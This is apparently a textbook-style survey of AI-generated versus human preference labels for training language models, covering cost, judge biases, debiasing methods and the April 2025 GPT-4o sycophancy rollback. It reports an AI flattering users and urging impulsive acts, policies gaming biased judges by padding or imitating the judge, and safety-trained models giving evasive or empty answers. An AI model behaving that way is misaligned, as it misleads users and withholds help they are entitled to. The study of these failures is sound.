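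In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a feedback model judges which is better according to another randomly drawn principle. The probabilities it assigns to the two responses become the label. These soft labels worked much better than recording only the winner. When the feedback model reasoned step by step first, it assigned nearly all the probability to one response, so the team limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. The team trained a reward model on the AI harmlessness labels and human helpfulness labels together, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

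Crowdworkers made 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons among 24 versions of the models. They found the policies trained on AI harmlessness labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human ones, and not much less helpful. At the prices Dubois and colleagues reported, labelling all 182,831 pairs would have cost about $55,000 with human labels, at 30 cents each, and $1,100 to $2,200 with AI labels.

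The human and AI annotators worked from different instructions, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare them. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who judged the policies to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers who made the older training labels had no such instruction. The policies also began from different models, since only the AI-labelled ones had been fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. Still, rewriting a principle and rerunning the feedback model is far cheaper than paying people to relabel a dataset.

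### AI and human feedback on the same pairs

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a closer comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing datasets of human preferences and had the company's PaLM 2 Large model label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 policy.

The AI annotator first explained the strengths of each response, then gave a probability that each was better. It did this twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and the team averaged the two results. Human evaluators ranked the trained policies' responses, or marked each one as harmless or harmful. Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of responses.

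| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries: the same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue: the same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless responses | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people had no significant preference between the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels for summaries or helpfulness. The AI-label policy did clearly better on harmlessness. The starting model gave harmless responses 64% of the time.

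Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06, based on GPT-4's prices, and a human label $0.67, based on Google's annotation service. At those rates, labelling the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with human annotators. Both policies were trained on the same number of labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well the policy trained on AI labels would have performed with an equal labelling budget.

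The AI labels matched human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between human annotators. This comparison probably favours the model, because the 78.0% figure covers only pairs where the human annotator was confident. Agreement was lower for dialogue, at 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness with the best prompts.

Labels that agreed with people more often didn't always produce a better policy. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet the policy trained on its labels had a length-corrected win rate of 59%, the same as with the large model's labels. But in a comparison of two prompts for the large model, whose labels agreed with people 78.0% and 76.1% of the time, people preferred the policy trained with the higher-agreement prompt 59% of the time. One comparison of each kind is too little evidence to determine how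 much annotator accuracy matters.

### What developers do now

Anthropic still trains its Claude models with written principles, but the 16 short ones have grown into a long document. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the January 2026 version at over 35,000 tokens. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training and has Claude produce many kinds of training data from it. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic also uses it to rank responses, as it did with the original principles in 2022.

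Human feedback remained important long after that first experiment. *Teaching Claude why* reports that when Anthropic trained Claude 4, released in 2025, the vast majority of its alignment training was standard RLHF data from chats. Anthropic now also describes training on documents that reflect the constitution, chats that demonstrate good answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of environments. Much of this material shows the model what to do instead of comparing two responses. Human and AI preference labels may therefore matter somewhat less at Anthropic than they did, though the company's descriptions don't include figures for the change.

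AI judges supply much of the preference data for open models. GPT-4o labelled the pairs for Tülu 3, and the Olmo 3 developers combined an AI judge's labels with delta learning. UltraFeedback, with its GPT-4 labels, was still a standard dataset in the 2026 experiments described earlier. Some researchers continue to use human labels. The Skywork team combined them with AI labels, and Banerjee and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, a 2025 Nvidia dataset in which people compared assistants' responses under explicit guidelines.

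In maths and programming, developers often need neither human nor AI annotators, because a program can check the answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) credits this approach with improving step-by-step reasoning, but still describes RLHF as the dominant method for alignment.

### Noisy people and consistent judges

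Suppose a share g of people would prefer response A to response B, and an AI judge picks A with probability g̃. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between g̃ and g. Collecting more labels from the judge improves the estimate of g̃ but does not reduce this bias.

Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes from Qwen 3 32B on every pair and used the majority as the label. On helpfulness, a single vote matched that majority 91.9% of the time on average, yet the votes accounted for nearly all of the one-cent price of each AI-labelled conversation. The extra votes removed some noise but couldn't correct a wrong preference that recurred across them. Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 randomly sampled explanations lowered the labels' agreement with people from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, perhaps because random sampling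 produced worse explanations.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a single quantity, the share p of people who prefer A. If n randomly chosen people each give one label, the expected squared error of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 0.25/n. An AI estimate that is off by b has a squared error of b² however many labels the developer buys. Human labels are therefore certain to be more accurate on average once

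n > 0.25 / b²

The break-even is 625 human labels if the AI estimate is off by 2 percentage points, 100 if it is off by 5, and 25 if it is off by 10.

The next table adds prices of 30 cents per human label and one cent per AI label. It assumes that people are evenly split, that the judge is off by 5 points and that each AI label is a single random vote. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error.

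| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10 | 15.8 points | 300 | 5.8 points |
| $30 | 100 | 5.0 points | 3,000 | 5.1 points |
| $300 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 30,000 | 5.0 points |

The AI labels are much better than human labels on a $3 budget but much worse on a $300 budget, and almost all the money spent on AI labels after the first few dollars is wasted.

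This calculation suits the evaluation of a finished model, where the win rate is a single proportion. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) describes the same choice between human estimates, which are unbiased but noisy in small samples, and AI estimates, which can be biased however large the sample. If an AI judge's win rate is off by 5 percentage points, a few hundred human comparisons should give a more accurate estimate.

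### Why 100 labels won't train a reward model

A reward model has to estimate which response people would prefer in pairs that nobody has labelled, which requires estimating far more than one number. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model represents each response with 4,096 features. If every feature needed 100 separate labels, the total would be about 410,000. The real number could be much lower, since one label provides information about many features and most features may barely matter. But noise in human labels is clearly a bigger problem here than in estimating a single share.

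The judge's bias can also be harmless. If 90% of people prefer response A and the judge estimates 85%, it still picks the more popular response. An error of 5 points changes the winner only when the true share is between 45% and 55%, where choosing the less popular response disappoints only slightly more people.

However, training can turn a small bias into a large one. Near an even split, 5 percentage points corresponds to a score gap of 0.2. Suppose the judge wrongly adds 0.2 for each extra paragraph. A policy that learns to add ten useless paragraphs raises its score by 2. A reward model trained on those labels would then give the padded answer an 88% chance of beating an equally good short one. Random human errors don't reward any particular habit.

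In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the biases seem to have done little harm. On helpfulness, the reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted new human choices 76.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the one trained on AI labels, but people rated the policies trained with them about equally. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was evidently a poor guide to what the policy would learn from it.

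Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI data at equal cost, using three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most of the gain from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars. With Olmo 3, the helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the team spent $1,000 on AI data, while the share of responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Human data from HelpSteer3 did little at $1,000, which bought only 769 examples at the assumed price of $1.30 each. At $13,000, it passed the best AI result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never passed the best AI result. With Llama 3.1, the best summary win rate was 72% with AI data and 59% with human data.

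One would expect a cheap, biased annotator to produce an early plateau. But one 8-billion-parameter model wrote all the AI-labelled responses, so the plateau could also reflect a lack of variety or quality in those responses. The experiment changed the conversations and responses along with the annotator, and an AI model judged the results. The experiment is useful for estimating what a budget buys, but it can't isolate the effect of replacing human labels.

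### Biases in AI judges

#### Position

Some AI judges favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 models each pair of responses in both orders. The largest model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first response and the smallest nearly always chose the second.

Position bias is the easiest to remove, by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose A deserves a score 0.5 higher than B, but the judge adds 1 to whichever response comes first. The judge then gives A an 82% chance of being better when A comes first and a 38% chance when A comes second. The average is 60%, close to the correct 62%. Swapping the order works because a response's position has nothing to do with its text. A longer response is still longer after the swap, so the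 same method can't correct for length bias.

#### Length and style

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) defines verbosity bias as a judge's preference for longer answers that are no better. People can have this bias too. In Lee and colleagues' summary test, which used human judges, correcting for length reduced the AI-label policy's win rate against the starting model from 71% to 59%, and the human-label policy's from 73% to 61%. Both policies' summaries averaged more than 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model's.

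An AI judge may exaggerate a slight human preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this by altering surface features of responses and measuring how strongly each feature correlates with a preference model's choices and with people's. If the correlation is much stronger for the model, the model has probably magnified a weak pattern in its training data. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) compares AI preferences with the engagement that answers received from real users of online platforms. The AI preferences were consistent with one another but didn't reliably carry over to real answers, and they may have given too much weight to explicitly logical presentation. Engagement isn't the same as quality, so this mismatch doesn't prove that the AI was wrong.

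These errors have a pattern, which is a problem for training losses that treat wrong labels as random flips. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, found systematic differences between a Qwen vision model's labels and human labels. A small set of human labels can help estimate and correct such differences.

The size of the error also depends on the task. *HRLAIF* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5's labels were significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. A judge that can't solve a problem may rely mostly on how convincing each answer looks.

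#### A judge's own writing

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) tested two Llama models as judges of summaries written by themselves, other models and people. Each favoured its own summaries, with self-preference scores of 0.258 for the smaller model and 0.238 for the larger, and both were strongly biased against summaries written by people. Fine-tuning the judges reduced these biases, most of all when the data came from people, but the larger judge still strongly preferred AI-written summaries.

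An AI judge that favours responses like its own is especially risky when it both labels the training data and scores the trained policy, because the policy can raise its score by sounding more like the judge. This risk applies to the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment, which used a Qwen judge in both roles.

Judges from different developers could also share tastes that people don't have. Banerjee and colleagues compared their judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with a newer Qwen model and with two members of their team. On helpfulness, the two AI judges agreed 84% of the time, while gpt-oss-20b agreed with the two people 72% and 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.44 between the AI judges and 0.43 and 0.50 between gpt-oss-20b and the people. By kappa, then, the AI judges agreed with each other no more closely than gpt-oss-20b agreed with the people. The human comparison used only 50 items, too few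 to detect anything but a large difference.

#### Safety training

A policy can learn to give formulaic responses if its judge consistently rewards caution. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against their AI-based harmlessness labels made some responses overly harsh, while others ended with stock phrases assuring the user that they were valued, even in reply to a question about white supremacy. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did drawing a different principle for each label.

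The safety-trained reward model Beaver is a more extreme case, as it rewarded empty answers. Using human labels doesn't prevent this failure, since human harmlessness labels also rewarded evasion in Anthropic's earlier work. The failure depends on whether the instructions make clear that a safe answer should still be useful.

In *HRLAIF*, human evaluators estimated that GPT-4 correctly told harmful responses from harmless ones about 88% of the time. A reward model could average out many of the mistakes if they were random, but if most were about one subject, such as medical questions, the policy would learn the wrong behaviour on that subject however many labels it had.

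### Whose preferences an AI label carries

So far, g has stood for the preferences of people in general, but an average can hide a sharp division. Suppose 70% of users always prefer a short answer and 30% always prefer a long one. An AI judge that always picks the short answer has these rates of agreement:

| Who supplies the label | Agreement with the 70% group | Agreement with the 30% group | Agreement with a random user |
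|---|---|---|---|
| The AI judge | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| A randomly chosen user | 70% | 30% | 58% |

Researchers often validate an AI judge by checking that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with people 70% of the time, while two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. The judge passes the check even though it is wrong about everyone in the minority. Similarly, the 78% agreement that Lee and colleagues measured doesn't show whether the other 22% were scattered mistakes or the consistent view of a minority.

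A soft label of 70% doesn't solve the problem, because it would be the same whether 70% of users always prefer the short answer and the rest prefer the long one, or every user chooses the short answer seven times out of ten. In the divided population, a policy that always writes short answers pleases 70% of users, while one that writes them 70% of the time pleases only 58%. To please everyone, the policy needs information about which kind of user it is answering, and an averaged label doesn't include that.

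The experiments described so far contain little direct evidence on how well AI labels match those of particular populations. Galatolo and Beloucif found that the same judge could match one dataset's labels far better than another's, but they didn't compare its agreement with different demographic groups. In Banerjee and colleagues' check on summaries, gpt-oss-20b agreed with one team member 78% of the time and with the other 66%, a difference of only six comparisons out of 50.

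Human datasets also differ from one another. Stanford's SHP dataset infers preferences from scores on Reddit comments. Banerjee and colleagues found that training on it left all three of their models below their untrained baseline on helpfulness. They suspect that Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as usefulness. Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and found no meaningful gain from either human or AI feedback after correcting for length. Since AI feedback didn't help either, the comments themselves may be poor training material for an assistant.

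When an AI judge labels responses using written principles, its labels are meant to reflect those principles rather than average opinion. The developer may therefore want the judge to disagree with the average crowdworker, and it matters who chose the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc for research and said that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers as well as Anthropic staff. Anyone can read and criticise such a document more easily than 100,000 separate labels, but publishing it doesn't give users a say in what it contains.

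A small pool of human annotators can misrepresent users as badly as an AI judge can. The break-even of 100 labels assumes that each label comes from a different person, drawn at random from the relevant population. If a developer hires 20 annotators at random from the population with the 70:30 split, the pool's split will typically be about 10 points off, and in about one pool in twenty, at least half of the annotators will belong to the smaller group. Collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't reduce that error. A 10-point error is twice the AI judge's 5-point bias in the earlier calculation, so the AI estimate would usually be better here.

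## Dividing a budget between human and AI annotators

AI labels are cheap but biased and human labels are expensive, so a developer with a fixed budget may want some of each. People can label the pairs the AI probably got wrong, which improves those labels directly. Or they can label a random sample that the AI has also labelled, which shows how far off the AI is on average. The two uses need different pairs, and both can leave the AI's confident mistakes in the training data.

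### Sending likely mistakes to people

In *RLTHF*, a team from Microsoft and UCLA had GPT-4o label every pair in a dataset, following a general description of the task. They trained a reward model on those labels, used it to score the same pairs, and subtracted the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from that of the one it chose. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern of the others. A difference near or below zero means that the reward model didn't fit the label well despite having trained on it, either because neither answer was clearly better or because GPT-4o had departed from its usual choices.

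The team kept GPT-4o's labels where the difference was large and flipped them where it was most negative. People were to label the pairs with the next-lowest differences. The team then trained a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that seemed most reliable. They left out a band of doubtful pairs and narrowed that band in later rounds.

Each round used human labels for 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, or 1% of the whole. In total, the process needed human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. The last reward model relabelled the full dataset, and DPO trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the new labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the trained model's answers against those of the model before DPO.

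| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's labels, with human labels on a random 6% or 7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6% or 7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after correction by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The experiment took its "human" labels from existing datasets and collected no new ones. The team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels that didn't match its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They reasoned that overworked annotators had made many mistakes, and that people with only 6% of the work would make fewer.

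The flips improved the trained policies, but labels that agree with one reward model are probably easier for another to learn than labels from real annotators. The corrections also drew on all 161,000 human labels in HH-RLHF, so the 6% figure assumes an unusually consistent annotator. The saving with ordinary annotators could be much smaller.

### What the targeting contributed

Much of RLTHF's saving comes from working on a quarter of the dataset. Within that quarter, people would label 24% of the pairs for HH-RLHF and 28% for TL;DR. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on that quarter, with people labelling every pair. Such a policy might also have done well, given how slowly quality grows with the number of labels.

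An ablation casts more doubt on the targeting, because sending likely mistakes to people raised accuracy very little by itself. With initial labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.8% when the team still sent likely mistakes to people but didn't repeat the human labels or leave out doubtful pairs. On TL;DR, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 83.7% with the full method and to 76.0% without those two steps.

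The random baseline in the table didn't repeat its labels or filter out doubtful ones, so it may have done badly because of how it used its labels rather than which pairs it labelled. A fairer test would apply both steps to the randomly chosen labels.

The win rates may also be noisy. If GPT-4o mislabelled a quarter of the pairs, human labels on a random 6% would correct only 1.5% of the dataset, yet the HH-RLHF win rate rose by 3.3 points. If such a small change can have that effect, RLTHF's 2.4-point lead over full human labelling could be partly due to chance.

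The Skywork team divided the work between human and AI annotators on a larger scale. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. At the team's stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, 500,000 labels would take more than three years, so people probably labelled far fewer pairs.

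### Correcting the AI with a random sample

Human labels can also measure the AI's average error. Suppose an AI labels 10,000 items and prefers response A on 70% of them. People label a random 400 of the same items. On those 400, the AI prefers A 68% of the time and people prefer it 60% of the time. The AI overstates the preference for A by 8 points in the sample, so the developer subtracts 8 points from the full result:

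corrected share = 70% − (68% − 60%) = 62%

The same sum can start from the human figure. People preferred A on 60% of the sample, but the AI's labels suggest that the sample was slightly less favourable to A than the full set, so the estimate goes up by 2 points. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give a general form with a weight λ, which for this example is

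corrected share = 60% + λ · (70% − 68%)

With λ at 1 the estimate is 62%, and with λ at 0 the developer ignores the AI and reports 60%. The sample is random, so on average the AI's share in the sample equals its share in the full set. Any λ fixed in advance therefore gives an unbiased estimate, and the choice of λ affects only how noisy the estimate is.

How much the AI helps depends on how often it disagrees with people on individual items, which can't be worked out from the averages. An 8-point gap could mean that the AI wrongly chose A on 9% of items and B on 1%, or A on 19% and B on 11%. The table shows the typical error of the estimate in each case. The 400 human labels alone give a typical error of 2.4 points.

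| Items on which AI and people disagree | Typical error with λ = 1 | Typical error with the best λ | Human labels needed for the same accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 points | 1.5 points | about 1,030 |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 2.0 points | about 590 |
| 30% | 2.7 points | 2.3 points | about 460 |

With 30% disagreement, roughly what Lee and colleagues found for dialogue, the simple correction gives a noisier estimate than using the human labels alone. Even with the best λ, 400 human labels are only as informative as about 460 would be without the AI. The correction removes the AI's 8-point bias in every row, but it substantially reduces the number of human labels needed only when the AI agrees closely with people.

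### Why hard cases make a bad sample

The correction assumes that the AI's average error is the same in the human-labelled sample as across all items. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 items are hard, and the AI overstates the preference for A by 24 points on those and by 4 points on the rest. Its average error is 0.2 · 24 + 0.8 · 4 = 8 points. If people labelled only hard items, 400 of them, the developer would subtract 24 points and conclude that people prefer A on 46% of items, instead of 62%.

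RLTHF conflicts with this because it assigns human labels to the pairs where the AI looks least reliable. Those labels are useful for correcting the AI's mistakes there, but judging the AI by them would make it look much worse than it is overall.

A developer can favour hard items and still estimate the AI's overall error, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. For example, people could label 200 hard items and 200 easy ones, each drawn at random from its group. Weighting the two measured errors by each group's share of all items gives 8 points again. If easy items have no chance of selection, no weighting can recover the AI's error on them.

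### Training on corrected labels

A trained policy depends on far more than one percentage, but the same subtraction works on a training loss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* introduces Debiased Direct Preference Optimization (DDPO), which minimises

average loss on the AI labels − average of w · (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The second average covers only the double-labelled pairs. The weight w is 1 if the same model wrote the responses in both sets. Otherwise, it gives more influence to pairs that the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses would have been likely to produce.

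When the person and the AI agree, the bracket is zero. When they disagree, it equals the policy's score gap for that pair, up to sign, because reversing a label changes the DPO loss by that amount. Each disagreement therefore pushes the policy away from the AI's choice, and the push doesn't weaken once the policy prefers the person's choice. A flexible enough policy could memorise these pairs and lower the loss without limit. The proofs exclude this by assuming bounded scores and limits on the policy's flexibility.

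Liu and colleagues describe this work in their survey as establishing guarantees for recovering human preferences from mostly AI labels. Leaving aside errors in w, the guarantee says that the policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(v · ν/n)

N is the number of AI labels, n is the number of double-labelled pairs, ν is the share of pairs on which AI and people disagree, and v measures the policy's flexibility. If ν is 25%, the second term is as small as it would be with four times as many human labels and no AI labels. But the formula gives an upper limit with unknown constants, and AI labels helped much less in the simpler example above.

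The team tested DDPO with double labels on 20% of the data. In the first three tests below, the "AI" labels were correct labels with a random 40% flipped. In the last, Qwen3 1.7B supplied the AI labels, while the much larger Qwen3 30B supplied the "human" labels and judged the results. The judges and opponents differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Task and source of the AI labels | DPO on mixed labels | DDPO | DPO on all correct labels | Share of the gap closed |
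|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, Qwen3 1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

Randomly flipped labels are a poor substitute for a biased judge's errors. Robust DPO can correct for random flips without any double-labelled pairs if the developer knows the error rate. The correction recovered less when the errors came from a real model. A second method, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, closed only 13% to 21% of the gap in a test with two models that agreed on 78% of summaries.

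The tests also didn't include a policy trained only on the 20% of correct labels. Discarding most of a dataset often lowers quality only slightly, so that policy might have performed almost as well as DDPO without using AI labels. *DeDPO* applies a similar correction to image generators and claims to match or beat training on fully human-labelled data.

### Leaving some of the bias in

Frankel and colleagues proved that adding AI labels can't reduce the variance of a fully corrected estimate below a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of human labels, unless the AI and human training signals are perfectly correlated. In the example with 20% disagreement, a million AI labels would still leave a typical error of 2.0 points.

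Their method, ABC-Align, goes below that floor by accepting some bias. It takes a weighted average of the AI's raw estimate and the corrected one. With plenty of AI labels, the best weight on the corrected estimate is

a = B² / (B² + s²)

where B is the AI's bias and s is the typical error of the corrected estimate. With a bias of 8 points and an error of 2, a is 0.94, so the developer should apply nearly the whole correction. If the bias were only 2 points, a would be 0.5.

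The developer doesn't know B and has to estimate it from the same few human labels. ABC-Align keeps updating its estimates or weights during training, and Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods of this kind in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Choosing the weights by the error of each training step carries some risk, because noise partly cancels over thousands of steps, whereas a leftover bias can keep pushing the policy in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues also propose a variant that removes the bias gradually.

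### Mistakes the AI makes with confidence

RLTHF looks for labels that are inconsistent with GPT-4o's other labels, so it can miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o always chose the longer answer, the reward model would learn to do the same. Pairs where the longer answer was wrongly chosen would then have large score differences, and RLTHF would keep those labels and train the next reward model on them.

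As a safeguard, the team has people check less than 0.1% of the data, drawn from the labels that look safest. For the quarter of HH-RLHF used in training, that is about 40 pairs. If 5% of the safe-looking labels were wrong, a sample of 40 would contain no mistakes about 13% of the time. The check can reveal that the AI has misunderstood the task, but it will often miss a fault confined to one subject or style.

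Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how common confident mistakes are. They studied JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities without any text, and passed its less confident verdicts to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In single verdicts on pairs of responses, 12% to 21% of JEV's mistakes had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25% to 41% of GPT-6 Astra's. A developer who sent only verdicts below 0.9 to human annotators would miss these mistakes.

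Passing JEV's uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 still worked well on average. On 1,610 new pairs, JEV kept 69% of the decisions, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. But JEV's confidence was a worse guide when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. On such pairs, its confidence was lower for a wrong verdict than for a right one 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the styles matched. On free prose with no reference answer, the accuracy of all the language model judges tested was close to chance, yet their confidence stayed high.

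An AI judge's low confidence may only mean that people disagree about the item. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) used existing labels to separate uncertainty that more labels could reduce from uncertainty caused by real disagreement among experts. On a dataset with many human opinions per item, sending experts the items with the most reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well.

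A second AI judge may not catch the first one's confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on 82 of 84 of JEV's most confident mistakes, the median verdict of three other language models was the same wrong answer. Some of the reference labels could be wrong, which would make the judges look worse than they are. If the labels are right, agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

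*Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) shows how mistakes shared by two models can bypass review. The task was to match shops to database records. The system accepted a label when both models agreed confidently and sent the rest to a review queue. Both models were wrong on only 9 of the 367 items in the queue. However, they had also agreed on 46 false "no match" labels, which the system accepted, so a reviewer would never see them. Two other model configurations failed to correct 24 of the 46.

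People therefore have to check some of the labels the AI is confident about. Suppose an AI labels 10,000 pairs and is unsure about 800. People label all 800 and a random 200 of the other 9,200. They overturn 320 of the uncertain labels and 10 of the confident ones. Those 10 are 5% of the sample, which implies about 460 mistakes among the confident labels, give or take 140. That is probably more than the 320 found in the uncertain group, and about 450 of them would still be in the training data.

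## Cheap human feedback: user ratings and hurried evaluators

Having people check an AI's confident labels helps only if they can spot the errors. Careful checking is expensive, so developers are tempted to use free user ratings or to give evaluators only a few minutes per answer. Both can teach a model to please people even when that makes its answers less accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

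On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. A week later, the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means pleasing or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or good judgement. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). The investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

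OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried it with those of other users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The company went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

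On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second post, it promised to add sycophancy tests, take testers' impressions more seriously and let volunteers try some versions early. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the A/B results looked good.

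### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI was less sure of the cause than of which rewards it had added, which tests it had run and what its testers had said. In what it called an early assessment, it said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post reports retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause, writing that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

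OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but such changes can still cause trouble together. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.6 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1.0 higher. With weights of 70% and 30%, the primary signal contributes 0.42 in favour of frankness and the thumbs signal contributes 0.30 in favour of flattery. If better memory then makes the flattery more personal and raises its lead in thumbs ratings to 1.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.45 to 0.42. Neither adding the thumbs signal nor improving memory would have been enough alone.

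The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI returned to a late-March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The reward added in April can't have caused the March version's sycophancy, although OpenAI says it uses thumbs ratings more generally to shape its models. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating.

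### What a thumbs-up measures

A paid annotator chooses between two answers, but a user sees only one and normally doesn't rate it. A thumbs-up therefore can't show whether the user would have preferred a franker answer, and nobody checks whether the answer was right. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, and they usually rate advice before trying it.

Very few users leave a rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied heart reactions to Meta's chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. The hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Users tended not to give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones.

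Suppose 70% of users find a frank answer useful and 1% of those give it a thumbs-up, while 30% enjoy a flattering answer and 5% of those give it a thumbs-up. If 1,000 people see each answer, the frank one gets 7 thumbs-up and the flattering one gets 15, and the ratio would be the same with a million people.

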